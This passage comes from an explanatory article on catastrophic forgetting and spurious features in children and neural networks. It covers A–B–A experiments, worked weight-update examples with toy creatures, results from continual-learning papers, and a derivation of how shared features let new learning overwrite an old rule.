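# Catastrophic forgetting when irrelevant information is added to a learned rule, in children and in neural networks

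## What it means to lose a learned rule, and what counts as irrelevant information

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt, near-total loss of earlier learning after new learning. The term comes from research on artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. Psychologists had long studied a milder loss in people, called retroactive interference, in which later learning worsens memory for earlier material. Experiments with young children, and more recently with adults, have cast doubt on the long-standard view that people forget gradually while networks forget all at once.

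Suppose a four-year-old learns that striped toy creatures are good and plain ones are bad. She soon sorts every toy correctly, including toys she has never handled. Then she gets a new batch with wings, hats and coloured feet, none of which affects whether a toy is good. When she goes back to the first batch, she sorts it no better than by guessing. A neural network trained in the same sequence can also drop to guessing on the first batch.

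Her mistakes alone do not show what went wrong. The new toys may have overwritten the rule, in which case she would need as long to relearn it as she took the first time. The rule may still be in memory but out of reach. Then a reminder might bring it back, or she might relearn it faster than she first learned it, an effect called savings. Or she may know that stripes matter but keep looking at the hats, and then she should recover as soon as somebody takes the hats away.

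### Rules, features and weights

A feature is a property of an item, such as stripes or a hat. A rule maps one or a few features to a response, and it also covers cases the learner has not encountered. A feature is relevant if the correct response depends on it, and irrelevant otherwise.

A rule must cover new cases, and the best-known demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, which used a network that learned simple sums, does not meet this requirement. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) objects that we credit a child with addition only if the child can add any two numbers. On this argument, a network that loses one group of sums while learning another had only memorised the answers, so its forgetting does not show whether it would have lost a rule.

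Forgetting a rule can be measured separately from forgetting the examples used to teach it. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, trained networks on ten input patterns whose targets mixed a general function with random noise. They then retrained the networks to give new targets for the same inputs, and tested how well the networks recalled the old targets and applied the function to inputs outside the training set. Networks with 10 or 100 times the units they needed to memorise the data retained more of both abilities than smaller networks did.

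The toy-sorting case is enough to show how a network learns. Give the network one input, *x*, for each feature, set to 1 if the toy has the feature and 0 if it does not. The network multiplies each input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly that feature pushes the answer up or down, and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The error measures how far this output *y* lies from the correct answer *t*. A common choice is E = ½(t − y)². Training then proceeds by gradient steps, small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For this network each step is

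wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take η = 0.25, a stripe weight of 0, and a toy with stripes and no other features, for which the correct answer is 1. The first step raises the stripe weight to 0.25, the second to 0.44, the third to 0.58, and so on towards 1. Weights for features the toy lacks stay where they are, because their *x* is 0. Larger networks place layers of "hidden" units between input and output, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, but they learn by steps of the same kind.

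Each training step depends only on the current example, so a step that improves the network's answer for a new toy can worsen its answer for an old one if both answers use the same weights. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain that forgetting is to be expected because training on a new task pushes the weights away from the values that suited the earlier one. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

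### The A–B–A design

To measure forgetting, researchers teach task A, then task B, then test task A again. The simplest score is accuracy on task A at the end of training minus accuracy at the retest. Since people also forget over time, a study of people needs a control group that does something other than task B before the retest.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, applied the design to a rule in the full sense. Adults learned where six plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. They had to memorise each summer position, but the winter position was always at a fixed angle from it, for instance 120° clockwise. The experimenters never revealed the winter position of one plant, so a correct answer for it showed that the learner was using the rule. After 120 trials, the adults did 120 more with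 six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30° or 180°. They were then retested on the original plants without feedback on winter answers, so that the test would not reteach the rule. Neural networks went through the same schedules. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) has since reused the task with networks alone, as a controlled test of continual learning, which means training a system on a sequence of tasks without it losing what it learned earlier.

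Accuracy alone can mislead in such a design. A learner who has abandoned a 120° rule for a 150° rule misses by only 30° on a dial where the largest possible error is 180°, so they look slightly imprecise even though they no longer use the first rule. Holton and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped curves, one centred on each rule, to each learner's retest answers to see which rule the answers followed. They took the weight on the second rule's curve as the measure of interference.

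### Three meanings of "irrelevant information"

In the strict sense, irrelevant information is a feature that does not affect the correct answer, such as a toy's hat when only its stripes matter. A feature is irrelevant only relative to a task. In an experiment that *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* re-analyses, people accepted or rejected pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness. One feature was relevant only in the "north garden" and the other only in the "south garden". Research on children's attention bears most directly on this meaning of irrelevance. Adults tend to concentrate on the features that define a category, while young children, according to *Exploration, Distributed Attention, and Development of Category Learning*, often spread their attention over both relevant and irrelevant features.

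A spurious feature is an irrelevant feature that happens to go with the correct response in the training data. If every good toy in the second batch wears a hat, a learner can do well on that batch by looking for hats, and the feedback won't correct this. The feature is locally spurious if the correlation holds only within one stage of training. Such a feature is more likely to disrupt a learned rule than one that varies at random, because the learner gains something by switching to it. Most of the evidence on such features comes from neural networks, where an experimenter controls every correlation in the data.

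People also use "irrelevant" for unrelated material the learner studies, or unrelated activity the learner performs, between mastering A and returning to it. Most memory experiments in children and adults concern this middle period, though much of what they put into it is more closely related to A than the word suggests. Psychologists describe the material with letters that stand for single items, not whole tasks. In an A–B, A–C experiment, the second list pairs the old cues with new answers, while in an A–B, C–D experiment both cues and answers are new. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* reports that first-list recall is typically worse after overlapping pairs than after entirely new ones. In *The cost of learning* (2015), both preschoolers and adults showed interference only for items that recurred from one phase to the next.

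Whether unrelated material appears to harm memory depends on the control condition. Many experiments use the C–D pairs themselves, which have new cues and new answers, as the control, a practice that *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes. This comparison cannot reveal any harm those pairs do. Delprato (1968), in *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, used a stricter control group, whose members learned no second list and crossed out digits instead. He counted a list with new cues and new answers among the procedures that weaken the first list. One explanation he reviews is that the setting itself acts as a cue, and both lists share it. The safer conclusion is that unrelated material does less harm than overlapping material, rather than no harm.

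### From word lists to networks

The human benchmark is a 1959 study by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood of what happens to a first list while people learn a second. Their subjects memorised eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got through the list once without error. They then practised new adjectives for the same syllables, with separate groups stopping after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials. Finally, as Delprato recounts, they saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. This procedure was meant to rule out the possibility that the new answer simply came to mind first and crowded out the old one. Recall of the first list still fell, but gradually, as practice on the second increased. People who had mastered the second list could still produce more than half of the first.

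According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with a network that learned arithmetic, using 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units. They trained it on the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five passes through the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

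The twos do not contradict the ones. One plus five is still six after a learner finds out that two plus five is seven, so the network's earlier answers did not need to change. The network represented each digit by three neighbouring active units, and digits that differ by one shared two of them. The problems 1+5 and 2+5 therefore differed in a single active input unit, even though they required different answers. By the strict definition, the experiment did not test irrelevant features, but it showed that new material can destroy old knowledge without conflicting with it.

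McCloskey and Cohen also simulated the Barnes and Underwood experiment, with extra input units to signal which list the network should recall. Here the two lists did pair the same cues with different answers. Performance on the first list fell almost to zero before the network got any of the second list right, and when prompted for an old answer, the network tended to produce something close to the new one.

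Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result with a different task, in which a learner studies items one at a time and must later tell them from new ones. His networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. The networks also differed from people in how they responded to more learning: their ability to tell studied items from new ones got worse, or rose and fell, whereas in people it improves. Adding hidden units did not fix the forgetting. This is in tension with the later result of Hewson and colleagues, although their largest networks had a hundred times as many units as the data required and learned a different kind of task.

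### Stability and plasticity

Learning systems have difficulty keeping old knowledge while taking in new, a problem researchers call the stability–plasticity trade-off or dilemma. Setting the learning rate to zero prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning. A lookup table, which stores every item in its own slot, is perfectly stable but cannot generalise to an item it has not stored. A network with shared weights can generalise because what it learns about one item changes its response to similar ones, but this also means that new learning can damage old answers.

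Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, early learning becomes so fixed that later material is hard to learn. They connect entrenchment with the finding that people process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later.

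In many older networks, entrenchment comes from the way backpropagation scales the error. Each unit passes its total input through an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, and backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of that curve, which is y(1 − y) for an output y. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same error produces a change some 25 times smaller. A unit that early training has driven close to 0 or 1 therefore hardly changes, even if its answer is now wrong. Adding 0.1 to the slope, known as the Fahlman offset, reduces the ratio to about three. In simulations that Mermillod and colleagues describe, the advantage of early-learned items disappeared with the offset and returned without it. Another group had found the advantage even with an offset, so the size or make-up of the training set probably matters as well. Catastrophic forgetting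 was also much weaker once the weights had become entrenched, although entrenchment slows later learning.

### Why the contrast with people came into question

The first challenge was about the training schedule. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the arithmetic network, removed the two problems that the ones and twos shared, and confirmed the collapse.

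| Passes through the twos | Ones correct, McCloskey and Cohen | Ones correct, Hetherington and Seidenberg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 30% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | – |
| 15 | 0% | – |
| 40 | – | 12.5% |

They then retrained the network on the ones together with the threes, which were new to it. After five passes it had 97.5% of the ones right, but over those passes it did about equally well on the threes. Its advantage on the ones appeared only over 25 passes. The network had kept some trace of the old sums, but less than the fast recovery suggests.

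Hetherington and Seidenberg's main objection was that schools don't teach arithmetic in separate blocks; children meet old problems again among the new ones. When they phased new problems in and old ones out gradually, the network still answered 91% of the old problems correctly 35 passes after it had last practised them. On this view, McCloskey and Cohen had compared people with networks under conditions that people seldom face. Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged that their objection does not explain away Ratcliff's result. Recognition experiments do present people with unrelated items in strict sequence, and the networks still behaved unlike people in that setting.

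If the schedule matters that much, people should forget badly when new experience isn't mixed with old. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the mildness of human forgetting to this mixing in everyday experience. It cites children who moved abruptly from a Korean-speaking to a French-speaking environment and showed no remaining knowledge of Korean vocabulary in behavioural tests. In the mid-1990s, *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, by Brashers-Krug et al., reported that people learning movements showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others. Age also matters. *The cost of learning* found that retroactive interference reached "catastrophic-like levels" in preschoolers.

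The older comparison lacked a single task for both kinds of learner. McCloskey and Cohen compared a network's results with data that Barnes and Underwood had collected thirty years earlier, and their arithmetic simulation had no human counterpart. Holton and colleagues gave adults and networks the same plants, rules and order of trials, and found similar patterns of interference in both. Among adults who learned a second rule that differed from the first by 30°, 47.5% applied the second rule when they returned to the original plants. The unfamiliar plants had been the only sign that a new task had begun.

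## How an added feature can displace a rule in a neural network

A network with two inputs is enough to show when an added feature harms a learned rule. Let x₁ stand for a toy's stripes, +1 for striped and −1 for plain, and x₂ for the paint on its feet, +1 for red and −1 for blue. Toys in the first batch have unpainted feet, so their x₂ is 0. The target is +1 for a good toy and −1 for a bad one, and it depends on the stripes alone: t = x₁. The network computes

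y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the sign of y is its answer. Training on the first batch brings w₁ to 1. If w₂ started at 0 it is still 0, and the weights are (1, 0).

### Four second batches

Suppose the toys in the second batch have painted feet, and the colour is unrelated to whether a toy is good. The output is still x₁ for every toy, so the error t − y is zero. Each training step changes a weight by η(t − y)xᵢ, which is also zero, so the network can train on these toys indefinitely without forgetting anything.

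Larger networks can behave in nearly the same way. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) trained networks with 256 hidden units to sort striped patterns by how closely packed the stripes were, whatever their tilt. They then trained the networks on more patterns. When the new patterns had a different tilt but the same category boundary, the networks' loss (a measure of error) on the first patterns rose from 0.076 to 0.079. When the boundary moved, so that old and new answers conflicted, the loss rose from 0.087 to 1.412.

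The harmless result depends on w₂ being 0, which is not guaranteed. Networks usually start from random weights, and because x₂ is 0 throughout the first batch, training on that batch does not change w₂. Suppose w₂ starts at 1.2. The network sorts the first batch perfectly, but a striped toy with blue feet gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and a plain toy with red feet gives 0.2. Both answers are wrong. The network is right only when stripes and paint agree, which is half the time, so its accuracy falls to chance before any training on the new toys.

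Yet w₁ is still 1, and the network still sorts unpainted toys correctly. A further training step, averaged over the four combinations of stripes and paint, leaves w₁ unchanged and multiplies w₂ by 1 − η. With η = 0.25, one such step lowers w₂ to 0.9, and the network again gets all four combinations right.

Now let the paint go with the correct answer: every good toy has red feet and every bad toy has blue. Let the paint also be bright enough to drive the network twice as strongly as the stripes do, so that x₂ = 2x₁. A network with weights (1, 0) makes no error on these toys and does not change. But training on the first batch may have stopped early, when w₁ had reached only some smaller value s. The network then has an error to correct, and since the inputs stand in the ratio 1 to 2, every step adds twice as much to w₂ as to w₁. Training ends when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, at the weights

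w₁ = s + (1 − s)/5 and w₂ = 2(1 − s)/5.

The stripe weight has gone up, so the new batch has overwritten nothing. A striped toy with blue feet nevertheless gives

y = w₁ − 2w₂ = 1.6s − 0.6,

which is positive only if s exceeds 0.375. At a learning rate of 0.25, w₁ is 0.25 after one step on the first batch and 0.44 after two, so one more step of early practice decides whether the network later goes by stripes or by paint.

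If the paint has strength a, so that x₂ = ax₁, the threshold is (a² − 1)/(2a²). It is zero when paint and stripes are equally strong, and it approaches 0.5 but never reaches it as the paint gets stronger. In this network, a rule that is half learned therefore survives paint of any strength, provided that only the error changes the weights.

Weight decay breaks that condition. It is a common training technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, to keep weights from growing large. Start again from the fully learned rule, (1, 0), and the bright paint. Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 sorts the second batch without error, and slight decay draws the network along this line towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.2, 0.4). On the way the weights are

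w₁ = 0.2 + 0.8d and w₂ = 0.4 − 0.4d,

where d starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The striped toy with blue feet gives 1.6d − 0.6. This is the earlier expression with d in place of s, so decay takes a mastered rule back through the same states as a rule that had less practice. If each step removes 0.1% of every weight, d falls below 0.375 after about 980 steps. The network sorts the whole second batch correctly all that time, so nothing in its training record would warn an engineer.

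| Second batch | Weights | Striped toy, unpainted feet | Striped toy, blue feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint unrelated to the answer, w₂ starts at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paint unrelated to the answer, w₂ starts at 1.2 | (1, 1.2), before further training | 1 | −0.2 |
| Bright paint matches the answer, rule learned to s = 0.25 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Bright paint matches the answer, rule fully learned, weight decay | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

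The amount of forgetting measured depends as much on the test as on the training. After weight decay, the network's output for unpainted toys still has the right sign, but only a fifth of its original strength. Counting correct answers in an A–B–A experiment would therefore show no forgetting, while the squared error, (t − y)², would rise from 0 to 0.64. If the test used toys with conflicting paint, the network would get every answer wrong.

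### Correlation, salience and practice

In these examples the paint matches the answer either perfectly or not at all. If one toy in twenty breaks the pattern, only the weights (1, 0) give the right answer for every toy. Training without decay eventually reaches them, but slowly, because stripes and paint predict the answer equally well for the other 19. With the bright paint and small steps, the network corrects the error common to both features about 31 times as fast as the error that distinguishes them. If training stops early, the network can therefore still rely on the paint.

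Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied both the correlation and the salience of an irrelevant feature, salience being how strongly the feature drives the network. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from ten classes, with a different digit for each class. The digit was either strong or faint. It matched the class in 15 of every 16 images or in 127 of every 128, and was random in the rest. They then measured errors on photographs whose digits were all random. Two standard image networks, both trained beforehand on a large collection of ordinary photographs, gave these error rates:

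| Digit in the training images | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 4% | about 7% |
| Faint, matches in 15 of 16 | 7.2% | 17.1% |
| Faint, matches in 127 of 128 | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Strong, matches in 15 of 16 | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Strong, matches in 127 of 128 | 25.3% | 52.4% |

Fading the digit helped ResNet-18 about as much as breaking the correlation more often. The difference between the two networks was as large as either effect, so the outcome depends on the network as well as on correlation and salience.

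Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested where in the network the damage arises. They trained some layers on images with matching digits and the others on images with random ones. In four types of network, 76 to 81% of the added error disappeared when only the last layer was trained with random digits. Most of what the networks needed to recognise the objects was still in the earlier layers, but the last layer gave it too little weight. They call the loss "core feature forgetting", though no network in the experiment learned the ten classes and then lost them. The term refers to how much worse a network trained on misleading images performs than a counterpart trained on clean ones.

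Salience also affects how early a network learns a feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of wide networks, a frequent spurious feature dominates early training if it is stronger than the relevant one. In the painted toys example, paint dominates early because the first step from weights of (0, 0) gives it twice the weight of the stripes, and its input is also twice as large. It therefore contributes four times as much to the output.

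Practice makes a rule harder to displace. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) examined networks that store several features in the same units, an arrangement called superposition. Sharing units made features easier to forget while they were weak and newly learned. Features that had grown stronger held up better, even when they shared units. This fits the threshold on s, but the weight-decay example shows that a rule's initial strength does not protect it forever.

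A network can also learn a strong new cue without losing the old rule. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, first trained networks on photographs from 100 classes, reaching 61.3% accuracy. They then continued training with a small patch on half of the images, whose colour or pattern identified the class. Accuracy rose above 98.5% on test images with the patch and stayed near 61.3% on images without it. The patch always identified the class when it appeared, but the networks still had to recognise the object in the other half of the training images. The equivalent in the toy example would be to leave half of the second batch unpainted.

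### Spurious and locally spurious features

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022), an early demonstration in continual learning, distinguishes spurious features from locally spurious ones. A spurious feature correlates with one class much more than with any other in the training data, but not in the test data. A locally spurious feature has this correlation within one task, but not over the whole sequence of tasks.

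His example is a network that learns to tell cars from bikes when all the cars so far are red and all the bikes are white. Colour is spurious if cars and bikes of other colours appear only in the test, because the training and test data then differ. If they appear in later training tasks, colour is locally spurious. The training data as a whole may then match the test data perfectly, and the network goes wrong because it learns from the data one task at a time.

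To study spurious features, Lesort divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into two groups, one of means of transport (including horses) and one of the remaining animals. He placed a 2 × 2 pixel square at a random position in each training image, using one colour for transport and another for animals. A network trained on a single task classified new images with the squares almost perfectly, but its accuracy was close to chance on images without them.

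He then trained networks on ten such tasks in a row, choosing new colours each time. The photographs stayed the same, so only their content predicted the answer in every task. The networks could in principle have learned from the changing colours that the squares were irrelevant. But their average accuracy on images without squares stayed below 70%, whereas a network trained on the same photographs with no squares reached 96.73%. Accuracy also fluctuated widely, and some networks found a good solution at one point in the sequence but lost it soon afterwards.

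The results so far come from training with a square in every image. Lesort also tried sequences in which only 75%, 50% or 25% of the images had one. At these levels, plain sequential training and replay, which mixes old examples into new training, did better than several specialised methods for finding features that hold across different data sets. Some of the specialised methods had an advantage only when every image had a square. Plain training could do well in this test of continual learning because each task repeated all the photographs, so the networks were trained again on the real distinction every time.

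Pretraining helped much more. When Lesort used a network already trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs with 100 classes, the problem with the squares almost disappeared. He cautions that this works because the squares are only noise. A feature such as colour can be irrelevant to one class and informative about another, and a pretrained network will usually represent it.

### Can a failed feature look like forgetting?

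Lesort argues more broadly that some of what researchers call forgetting is the failure of a feature that was only valid locally. He tested this with an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. He froze pretrained networks and trained only a final layer on top. The images came from four standard collections, each divided into five tasks with different classes. Each task had its own section of the final layer, which he froze when that task ended.

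Lesort tested the finished classifier first on choosing among the classes of a single task, then on choosing among the classes of all five. Accuracy was far lower in the second test, although the weights were the same. Because choosing among more classes is harder in itself, he ran the same comparison with a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. Its accuracy fell much less. He also ruled out the possibility that some sections of the final layer produced larger outputs than others. He concluded that the original classifier had relied on features that separated the classes within a task but not across tasks.

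The argument is sound for tests that pool all the classes, which are common in continual learning, but it does not explain a fall in accuracy on task A alone. A network that learned to tell cats from ships by the blue water can still do so when the test again contains only cats and ships. In an A–B–A design, the fall must come from training on B, for instance from a locally spurious feature like the paint. In that case, the network may well have learned the right rule and then come to rely on it less.

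One consequence is that forgetting can be useful. If a network solved an early task through a spurious feature, it has to lose that solution before it can find a better one, and its error on the early task may rise in the meantime. Methods that protect the weights important to old tasks would also protect the weights that carry the mistake. (The phrase "spurious forgetting" means something different. As *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) explains, it refers to lost performance that brief training on a few old examples can restore.)

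### A clean first task and a misleading second one

The experiment most similar to the one with painted toys is in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023). Networks first learned a set of classes from images, half of them in colour and half in grey, so colour did not predict the class. In the second task, which had new classes, up to 99% of the images in some classes were in colour and up to 99% of the images in the other classes were in grey. The researchers then took first-task images that the network classified correctly, switched each one between colour and grey, and counted how many the network now misclassified.

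More of them did so after a misleading second task than after a balanced one. The misleading correlation had changed how the network responded to images from a task it had learned properly. The effect was largest with plain sequential training and smallest with frozen weights. Photographs of faces, in which gender was correlated with apparent age, gave a similar result. A third set of images, with watermarks as the misleading feature, showed no difference. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the networks' tendency to assign old images to the newest classes whether or not the second task was biased.

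Bias from a misleading first task also often carried over into a balanced second task, and methods designed to prevent forgetting made this worse.

In a later experiment, the added feature acted as a distraction. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained networks on eight groups of classes and then on four new groups, two of which had a magenta patch in the corner of every image. On those two groups, the networks scored 60.0% with the patch visible and 69.5% when a black square covered it. Networks trained only on the new groups scored 62.8% with the patch visible and 60.8% with it covered, a difference within the variation between runs.

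The 9.5-point gain is surprising because the experienced networks had never seen these groups without the patch during training. Unlike the random paint on the toys' feet, the patch continued to hurt performance after training. But both groups had the same patch, so it could not help the networks tell them apart. The experiment used one type of network and four runs, and the scores are for the new classes, not the eight groups learned first.

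### Remembering every task and still missing the rule

A network can keep its accuracy on every old task without learning the rule the tasks share. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, built computer-generated scenes to show this. In all three tasks, a scene is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each task also has an added object that appears in all of its positive scenes and none of its negative ones. This object is blue in the first task, metal in the second, and large in the third.

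The researchers made two versions. In the "disjoint" version, each misleading feature appears only in its own task, so a network can solve all three tasks with the rule "blue or metal or large" and ignore spheres and cubes. In the "strict" version, a blue object can appear in positive or negative scenes of the other two tasks, so this shortcut fails once the tasks are combined. The final test used scenes in which none of the three features was correlated with the answer. A ResNet-18 trained directly on such scenes scored 97.0%.

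| Training of ResNet-18 | Disjoint: first task, at the end | Disjoint: final test | Strict: first task, at the end | Strict: final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 50.0% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Replay from a store of 100 images | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| Keeping all earlier data | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| All tasks together from the start | – | 50.0% | – | 95.7% |

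In the disjoint version, replay prevented forgetting completely, but the network still performed at chance on the final test. In the strict version, a network that kept all earlier data was eventually trained on the same scenes as one that had all the data from the start, yet it scored 23 points lower. What it had learned from the first task alone seems to have hindered it later. Busch and colleagues also tested a system that first identifies the objects in a scene and then reasons about their properties. It scored 69.9% when it kept all earlier data and 70.8% when it had all the data from the start, so the effect of order does not appear in every kind of learner.

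The first task already contained a misleading feature, so these networks had no chance to master the rule before training on one. The experiment therefore shows how an early shortcut can prevent a network from learning a rule, but not whether a later shortcut would displace a rule already learned.

Replay can even create a locally spurious feature. Some systems generate artificial images of old classes instead of storing real ones, so during training every image of an old class is artificial and every image of a new class is a real photograph. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) found that a network can learn this difference instead of what the images show. After the last task, the network assigned most real photographs of old classes to the newest classes, the only ones it had seen real photographs of in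 that stage. The accompanying proof also involves salience, since it applies when the difference between real and artificial images is much stronger than the difference between classes.

### When accuracy hides the change

Further training won't remove a spurious feature if the new data contain the same correlation. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network for reading chest X-rays in which one component responded to text printed in the corners of the images. The text was correlated with how common disease was at each institution, so it helped predict the diagnosis. Of 123 images that triggered this response, 121 still did after the researchers retrained the whole network on the medical task. As with the fully trained toy network, there was no error to change the weights.

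Accuracy on familiar data can also stay high while a network shifts from relevant features to irrelevant ones. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) calls this explanation drift. For example, a network that used to identify a bird by its beak might come to rely on the leaves behind it. Researchers can detect the shift with a map of how much each pixel contributed to the answer. One remedy stores such a map with each replayed image and penalises later departures from it. Elisha and colleagues point out that the penalty preserves the mistake if the network was already relying on the leaves when the map was stored.

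Their alternative takes its targets from outside the network. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a second program finds them in the images. Training then increases those regions' share of the answer. The contributions of all the pixels add up to roughly the strength of the answer, so the researchers hypothesize that a larger share for the beak leaves less for the background.

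When the spurious feature was noise injected into images, their network scored 64.2% and the method with stored maps scored 31.5%. A method from Lee and colleagues, which retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of stored examples, scored 51.4%. On photographs of skin conditions, where the spurious feature was skin tone, their network scored 60.5%, only slightly above the 58.1% of the best specialised competing method.

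When researchers have recorded the misleading variable for every example, they can remove its influence more directly. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer that estimates how much of each internal feature the variable predicts, subtracts that part, and updates the estimate as new data arrive. The researchers tested it on artificial data in which the variable's distribution changed over five stages of training. The network's accuracy stayed level as they gradually faded the variable out of the test images, as expected if the network was no longer using it.

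## How shared representations let new learning overwrite an old rule

In the painted-toy network, the added feature had its own weight, and the harm came from how that weight grew. New learning can also damage an old answer through features that old and new items share. For a single unit, a short formula gives the exact damage.

### The overlap formula

Suppose toy A has stripes and a tail and is good, while toy B has a tail and spots and is bad. With the features in the order stripes, tail, spots, the two toys are

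x_A = (1, 1, 0), target +1

x_B = (0, 1, 1), target −1

As in the earlier toy networks, a training step on B changes each weight in proportion to B's value for that feature, so any number of steps on B adds some multiple c of the list x_B to the weights. This changes the output for B by c‖x_B‖², where ‖x_B‖² is the sum of the squares of B's features. If e_B is the error on B (target minus output) before this training, the unit has learned B completely when c‖x_B‖² = e_B.

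The same weight change alters the output for A by c(x_A·x_B). The dot product x_A·x_B multiplies the two lists feature by feature and adds the results. Replacing c with e_B/‖x_B‖² gives

change in the output for A = e_B · (x_A·x_B) / ‖x_B‖²

When every feature is 0 or 1, the fraction is just the share of B's features that A also has.

Training on A from zero weights produces the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), which give the correct output of 1 for A and an output of 0.5 for B, so e_B is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. A has one of B's two features, so learning B changes the output for A by −1.5 × ½ = −0.75, from 1 to 0.25. The weights are then (0.5, −0.25, −0.75).

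The weights (1, 0, −1) give the right answer for both toys and ignore the irrelevant tail, so the two toys do not contradict each other. But after training on A alone, half of the output for A came from the tail, and training on B then made the tail's weight negative. The stripe weight is still 0.5, so the new error on A comes entirely from the tail, an irrelevant feature that the toys share. If training keeps alternating between the toys, the error on A after each turn on B is a quarter of what it was after the previous turn on B, and the weights approach (1, 0, −1).

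A further irrelevant feature can make the loss worse or milder, depending on which toys have it. Give both toys a hat and start again from zero weights:

| Toys | Share of B's features that A has | Error on B before training on it | Output for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hats | 1/2 | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| Both toys wear a hat | 2/3 | −1.67 | −0.11 |
| Only B wears a hat | 1/3 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

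The unit now gets A wrong when both toys have hats. If only B has a hat, part of the correction goes to the weight on the hat input, so the unit's response to A worsens less than it did without hats.

Learning a new item does no damage if the unit already gets it right or if it shares no features with the old item, because the damage is the product of the error on the new item and its overlap with the old one. Learning can change the output for the old item even when both items have the same answer. If B were also good, its error would be 0.5, and learning it would raise the output for A from 1 to 1.25.

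Some of this carries over to larger networks. The first training step on a new task is large when the network's errors on that task are large. Bell and Lawrence trained networks on 30 random pairs of tasks and measured the largest component of that first step. Its size predicted how much of the first task the network later forgot, with a correlation of 0.87 for striped patterns, 0.83 for handwritten digits and 0.67 for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

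### When hidden layers learn their own features

In a network with hidden layers, overlap depends on how the network represents the items as well as on the items themselves. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, derived a general version of the formula. Define forgetting as the rise in half the squared error on task A since training on A ended. While the network trains on task B, forgetting grows at the rate

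−Σ e_A · K(A, B) · e_B

where the sum runs over every pair of one old and one new example. K measures how far a weight change that raises the output for the new example also raises the output for the old one. For the single unit, K is x_A·x_B and never changes. In a deeper network, K depends on the current weights, so the overlap between two tasks can grow or shrink during training. The formula also implies that forgetting starts slowly after a rule has been fully learned, because e_A is zero at first.

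This rate describes the network as a whole. To find out what happens to individual features, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed a simplified network they call the feature-reader model. Each feature i has a vector φᵢ, a list of numbers that gives the pattern of hidden activity the feature produces. The hidden layer adds up the vectors of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ. A set of readout weights w then turns the total into an answer:

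y = w·(f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …)

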